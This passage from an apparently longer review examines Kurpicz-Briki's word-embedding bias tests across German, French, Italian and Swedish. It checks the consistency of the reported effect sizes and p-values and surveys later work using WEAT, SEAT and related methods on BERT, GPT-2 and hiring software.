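| Italian WEAT6, names from Switzerland | 3.14 | 0.001 | d is impossible |
| Italian WEAT7 | 0.16 | 0.04995 | 0.39 |
| Italian WEAT8 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Swedish WEAT5 | 1.58 | 0.040 | below 0.001 |
| Swedish WEAT6 | 3.74 | 0.126 | d is impossible |
| Swedish WEAT7 | 0.23 | below 0.001 | 0.33 |
| Swedish WEAT8 | 0.46 | 0.002 | 0.20 |
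| Swiss and foreign names, pleasant words | 1.03 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Swiss and foreign men's names, work words | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.48 |
| Swiss and foreign women's names, work words | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.46 |

Three effect sizes are above 2, the maximum when the target lists are the same length, as they are in all three tests. In the test of men's names and work words, the effect size is too small for the p-value. The p-value means that only about 26 of 100,000 random splits score higher than the real one, but an effect size of 0.02 would put the real split almost exactly in the middle, so the p-value and effect size columns cannot both follow the standard definitions.

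The argument about working mothers depends on the Swedish WEAT6 result, which is among those affected. Its effect size (d) is the largest in the table, but its p-value is too high for significance. If the p-value is right, d should be around 0.6 to 0.8, a moderate bias that sixteen names are too few to confirm. If the effect sizes are at least in the right order, Swedish has a stronger career and family bias than Italian. Neither reading supports the claim that Swedish lacks the bias.

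The contrast between German and Swedish on WEAT7 is no firmer. Both have a published effect size of 0.23, but only the Swedish result is statistically significant, with a p-value below 0.001 compared with 0.65 for German. The German figures for WEAT7 and WEAT8 are at least consistent with each other if their p-values are two-sided.

### What is left of the cultural explanation?

The Implicit Association Test suggests that stereotypes are no weaker among German and French speakers than among English speakers. One might expect them to be weaker if culture explained the weaker German and French results in word embeddings. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan list earlier results from human participants, in which the association of men with science had an effect size of 0.38 for English and 0.42 for both German and French. For career and family, the effect sizes were 0.38 for English and French and 0.40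 for German. Yet in their word vectors, the career and family bias was about twice as large in English as in German or French. The participants in such tests are not a representative sample of a country, and human and vector scores are not comparable in size, but the human results show no sign of a similar gap between the languages.

The practical half of Kurpicz-Briki's conclusion still holds. Developers can't assume that a translated English test will work in German, as two independent translations of WEAT7 and WEAT8 showed no significant bias. The German biases in WEAT5 and WEAT6 also hold, as does the 2021 result for Swiss names against Kosovan, North Macedonian and Turkish ones, where d and p agree. The two tests with work words need to be recalculated before anyone relies on them. Their lists contain no word for war, so they could have shown whether the origin bias reflects more than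 news from the Balkans.

Nobody has proven or refuted the claim that culture causes the differences. Kurpicz-Briki's group has become more careful about this. Rankwiler and Kurpicz-Briki wrote in 2024 that their results suggest but do not prove that the particular language matters, and that a stronger claim would need the same lists in more languages.

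## How have later researchers used and tested the study?

Kurpicz-Briki's own group in Bern has done much of the later work on her study, including the 2021 tests in Italian and Swedish. Researchers elsewhere have reused some of her word lists, cited her findings, or tested the same kinds of bias with their own lists.

### Bias in student peer reviews

Wambsganss and colleagues, at EPFL in Lausanne and the University of St. Gallen, wanted to know whether software that analyses student writing could pick up biases from it. They collected 9,165 German peer reviews, written between 2015 and 2019, in which master's students commented on each other's business models. They ran WEAT1 to WEAT9 using Kurpicz-Briki's German word lists where these existed and their own translations for the rest. They left out GER-1 and GER-2.

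The researchers first searched the whole collection for sentences that contained both target and attribute words, and found six. Students have little reason to use target words such as "Mehmet" or "Ursula" when they discuss a business model. The researchers concluded that the reviews showed no significant bias, but six sentences are too few to show whether the reviews were biased.

Next they trained GloVe vectors on the reviews alone, which come to about two million words. They could not run eight of the nine tests because the vectors lacked the necessary words. In the remaining test, WEAT6, female names were closer than male names to career words, with a score of −0.75 on a scale from −1 to 1. This result looks unstable, because for the reviews from 2017 to 2019 the score was −0.91 overall, but 0.39 for reviews by men and 0 for reviews by women.

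Finally, they tested three pre-trained German language models before and after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of texts, in this case the reviews). The table shows the four tests Kurpicz-Briki had adapted.

| Test | BERT, before and after | T5, before and after | GPT-2, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT5: origin of names | 0.67, 0.90 | −0.38, −0.29 | 0.74, 0.64 |
| WEAT6: career and family | 0.61, 0.44 | −0.56, −0.46 | 0.79, 0.61 |
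| WEAT7: mathematics and arts | 0.40, 0.54 | 0.73, 0.51 | 0.14, 0.01 |
| WEAT8: science and arts | −0.24, −0.10 | 0.22, 0.08 | −0.28, −0.29 |

BERT and GPT-2 agree with Kurpicz-Briki's German results for names, while T5 reverses both. (The article also gives average origin scores of 1.25 for BERT and 1.75 for GPT-2, but the scores in its appendix average only 0.54 and 0.67.)

Wambsganss and colleagues write that fine-tuning seems to increase the bias, but only three of the twelve scores in these four tests moved further from zero. The clearest increase was in BERT's origin bias, from 0.67 to 0.90. When they fine-tuned BERT only on reviews by men or only on reviews by women, it scored 0.66 and 0.67, almost the same as before fine-tuning. The increase may depend on the amount of text, or it may be due to chance in one training run.

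### From fastText to BERT

Rankwiler and Kurpicz-Briki tested whether the 2020 results also hold for contextualized embeddings. Because BERT needs each word to be in a sentence, they used the Sentence Embedding Association Test (SEAT), a version of WEAT that places the words in sentences with almost no other content, such as *Dies ist eine Frau* ("This is a woman"). GPT-4 wrote the German sentences. BERT produces one vector for each sentence, and the rest of the calculation is the same as in WEAT.

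They also built new lists, CW1 to CW5, from a workshop in Switzerland on bias in the labour market. The participants included human resources professionals, AI specialists, members of non-governmental organisations and workers, according to SocietyByte's *Bias in Language Models and Data Augmentation for AI in Mental Health* (2024). CW2, for example, compares words such as *Effizienz* (efficiency) and *Ablenkung* (distraction) with words for older and younger people.

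| Test | fastText | German BERT |
|---|---|---|
| GER-1: fields of study and gender | d = 1.74, p < 0.001 | d = 0.58, p = 0.005 |
| GER-2: reason, emotion and gender | d = 1.43, p = 0.002 | d = 0.98, p < 0.001 |
| WEAT7: mathematics, arts and gender | d = 0.23, p = 0.65 | d = −0.04, p = 0.594 |
| WEAT8: science, arts and gender | d = 0.11, p = 0.83 | d = −0.36, p = 0.98 |
| CW1: productivity and family | d = 1.26, p = 0.003 | d = 1.04, p < 0.001 |
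| CW2: productivity and age | d = 0.91, p = 0.023 | d = 0.99, p < 0.001 |
| CW3: immigration and traditionalism | d = 0.67, p = 0.141 | d = −0.14, p = 0.744 |
| CW4: hobbies and gender | d = 1.46, p = 0.003 | d = 1.11, p < 0.001 |
| CW5: productivity and gender | d = 1.10, p = 0.002 | d = 0.55, p < 0.001 |

The same tests succeed and fail in both models, and the correlation between the two models' effect sizes is about 0.80. Rankwiler and Kurpicz-Briki point out that the two models share some training text, which could explain part of the agreement.

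The BERT result for GER-1 is weaker than its p-value suggests. Randomly shuffling ten fields of study gives effect sizes with a standard deviation of about 0.67, so an effect size of 0.58 could easily arise by chance. The p-value is low because the test shuffles sentences instead of fields. The effect size and p-value together imply that there were about 80 sentences, or eight per field. But short sentences about the same field, such as *Informatik* (computer science), are not independent evidence about that field. A safer test would average the sentences for each field and then shuffle the ten averages.

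On WEAT8, a p-value of 0.98 means that only about 2 per cent of regroupings gave a lower score than the real one, so in BERT the science words were closer to the female words than the arts words were. The BERT and GPT-2 models that Wambsganss and colleagues tested also had negative scores. Grammatical gender could explain these results.

The workshop lists support Kurpicz-Briki's view that local knowledge helps to find biases. Three of the four showed significant bias in both models. The exception was CW3, and the researchers suspect that its two attribute lists, "traditionalists" and "communicators", are not really opposites. They added CW5 after seeing the other results, so it is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance. They also wondered whether the models associate typically male hobbies with productivity, but a direct test did not confirm this.

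### A toolkit for testing hiring software

The workshop was part of BIAS, a four-year European project on AI in recruitment with nine partner institutions. In their technical report on the project's software, Puttick and colleagues list German, Dutch, Icelandic, Norwegian, Turkish and Italian among its languages, but not French, so it is unclear whether the project continues the French half of the 2020 study.

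The software lets a user choose a model, a set of word lists and a method of measuring bias. Besides WEAT and SEAT, it offers methods that use a model's predictions instead of its vectors. One of these, the log probability bias score, compares how likely a model is to fill a blank with "he" or "she".

Suppose a model completes "___ is a programmer" with "he" 60 per cent of the time and "she" 10 per cent of the time. With "programmer" also left blank, the figures are 40 and 20 per cent. The score is ln(0.6/0.4) − ln(0.1/0.2), or about 1.10, and a positive score means that the model associates "programmer" more strongly with "he" than with "she". Dividing by the second pair of figures corrects for one pronoun being more likely overall. Complete sentences are hard to generate automatically in languages with grammatical gender, so the software initially pairs the two words without a verb.

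### What researchers cite the study for

*Data Bias According to Bipol* (Pagliai, van Boven and colleagues, 2024) cites Kurpicz-Briki's study as evidence that bias also affects languages with fewer resources than English, and her results support this well. Puttick and colleagues, from her own group, make a stronger claim in the technical report. They cite the 2020 and 2021 papers as evidence that bias can depend on language and culture, but the evidence that it depends on culture is much weaker.

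Pagliai and colleagues cite the study but take a different approach. They trained their German bias classifier on almost two million machine-translated English comments, and they acknowledge that such translations may miss culture-specific biases. Kurpicz-Briki designed GER-1 and GER-2 to address this problem.

### A review of 32 studies

*A systematic review of bias detection methods for non-English word embeddings* (Puttick, Ikae and colleagues, 2025) surveys the wider field. Kurpicz-Briki is one of its seven authors, so its assessment of her study is not independent.

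For one literature review, researchers searched three research databases and Google Scholar for work published since 2016 on any of 51 official languages of Europe other than English. They read 35 papers in full and kept 32. German was the most common language, with 16 studies, and French appeared in 10. Gender was the main subject of 25 papers and came up in six more, while only two covered age. Fifteen papers used some version of WEAT. Most of the studies started with translated English material, and few adapted it to local circumstances.

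According to the review, Kurpicz-Briki's 2020 study removed all pronouns from the male and female word lists and ran WEAT6 with two sets of names in each language, one Swiss and the other from Germany or France. The use of two sets probably explains why the French test confirmed the English result only "in part". One set may have shown a significant bias while the other did not.

However, the review's tables contain errors about the study. One lists the targets of WEAT6 as local and foreign names, although the test compares male and female names. Another lists the study's embeddings as GloVe and word2vec instead of fastText.

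Puttick and colleagues say that Kurpicz-Briki's new lists suit regional testing better than the original WEAT lists because she based them on local sources. They also criticise her terminology, writing that it is unclear whether "cultural differences" has a specific meaning in her study or is a way to avoid the words "race" and "ethnicity".

They also report that Pestova (2021) drew on Kurpicz-Briki's lists for Russian tests. One of these, on rationality and emotionality, uses a translation of a list based on 18th-century German ideas.

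### Word lists from native speakers

España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño limited CA-WEAT, their collection of native speakers' lists, to two associations that should be much the same everywhere, that flowers are more pleasant than insects and that musical instruments are more pleasant than weapons. A large difference between languages therefore points to a problem with the words, the text or the model rather than to a cultural difference.

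They asked each volunteer for 25 common words per category. Translating even such simple words had caused problems. In Spanish, "fiddle" and "violin" both become *violín*, and *hoja*, the translation of "blade", also means a sheet of paper. They analysed 82 sets of lists in nine languages, including German but not French.

Effect sizes varied less between languages when researchers used the typical result from several native speakers' word lists than when they used one translated list. The choice of words may therefore explain some of the variation in studies with a single list per language, such as Kurpicz-Briki's. The researchers tested harmless associations, though, and real cultural differences could still affect social biases.

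Single lists also missed associations that almost certainly exist. In one set of English vectors, three of the five lists by American English speakers gave results compatible with no preference for flowers over insects. A null result from one German list is therefore weak evidence that there is no link between men and mathematics. BERT and similar models did worse still, and some placed insects closer to the pleasant words. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño gave these models single words without sentences, so their results do not transfer directly to SEAT, but they are a reason to be cautious about a negative result from BERT.

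In *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023), Mukherjee, Raj and colleagues tested social biases in 24 languages, including German and French. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the English word lists, added masculine and feminine forms, and suggested five further words per category. Human translations usually gave larger effects than Google's. In German, however, a gender bias that was significant with Google's translations was not significant with the full set of native speakers' words. This makes it less likely that poor translation caused the weak German results in Kurpicz-Briki's 2020 study.

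They did not use WEAT5 because they considered its American names irrelevant to other languages. Their own immigration test compares words for immigrants and non-immigrants with respectful and disrespectful words. The ten languages they name as showing this bias in a multilingual model do not include German or French. This does not contradict Kurpicz-Briki's origin results, since a model can treat the word "immigrant" differently from the name Mehmet.

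Mukherjee and colleagues also show how easily researchers can find a cultural explanation for a surprising score. A Thai model placed insects closer than flowers to pleasant words, and they suggested that this was because people in Thailand eat insects. Their Thai annotator agreed that eating insects was common but did not associate it with liking or disliking them. The researchers conclude that WEAT is an inconsistent measure of bias.

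### Do the scores predict what an application does?

The most serious objection to all these tests is that a biased embedding does not necessarily produce a biased application. Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found only a weak correlation between embedding scores and bias in applications, according to the review by Puttick and colleagues. Their study was the only one of the 32 reviewed that measured bias in an application. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues recommend using embedding scores to study bias in human writing, but not to measure how biased a model is.

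Despite their objection, Kurpicz-Briki can still use WEAT to show that German web text associates engineering with men, since that is a claim about human writing. But she cannot infer from GER-1 that a tool for recommending degree courses would steer women away from engineering. Somebody would have to test that by giving the tool matched profiles of men and women and comparing its recommendations.

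Rankwiler and Kurpicz-Briki accept the objection, writing that WEAT and SEAT "can at best be a signal of bias". They used only these tests because there is little material for testing applications in languages other than English. They also cite Wambsganss and colleagues' finding that bias can change during fine-tuning. But that study measured embeddings before and after fine-tuning, so it does not show how a program that grades essays would treat students.

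Other tests may better predict how a model behaves. Pieter Delobelle and colleagues (2022) found that tests based on a model's predictions matched bias in job-related applications much better than WEAT or SEAT did. One such test, CrowS-Pairs, measures whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotypical sentence than to a nearly identical one about another group. French researchers have translated its sentence pairs into French and added French stereotypes collected from volunteers.

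### Models that only return text

Researchers need a model's vectors to run WEAT and its probabilities to run CrowS-Pairs, and companies often keep both private. Word lists like Kurpicz-Briki's therefore remain usable with open models, but researchers who study closed models have to judge the text those models generate. In their review, Puttick and colleagues call for separate research on closed models and note that most earlier studies of modern language models used small ones, with around 100 million parameters.

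The review covers two studies of generated text, one including French and the other German. Debora Nozza and colleagues (2021) wrote 420 sentence openings about men and women in each of five languages, including French. They counted how many of a model's 20 most likely completions contained a word from a dictionary of hurtful terms. This method requires no access to vectors, but it can miss insults made of ordinary words.

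For German, Angelie Kraft and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on 1,157 sentences to judge whether a text presents a person positively, negatively or neutrally. It gave more positive ratings to texts about women, and Kraft and colleagues traced this apparent bias in women's favour to sexist stereotypes.
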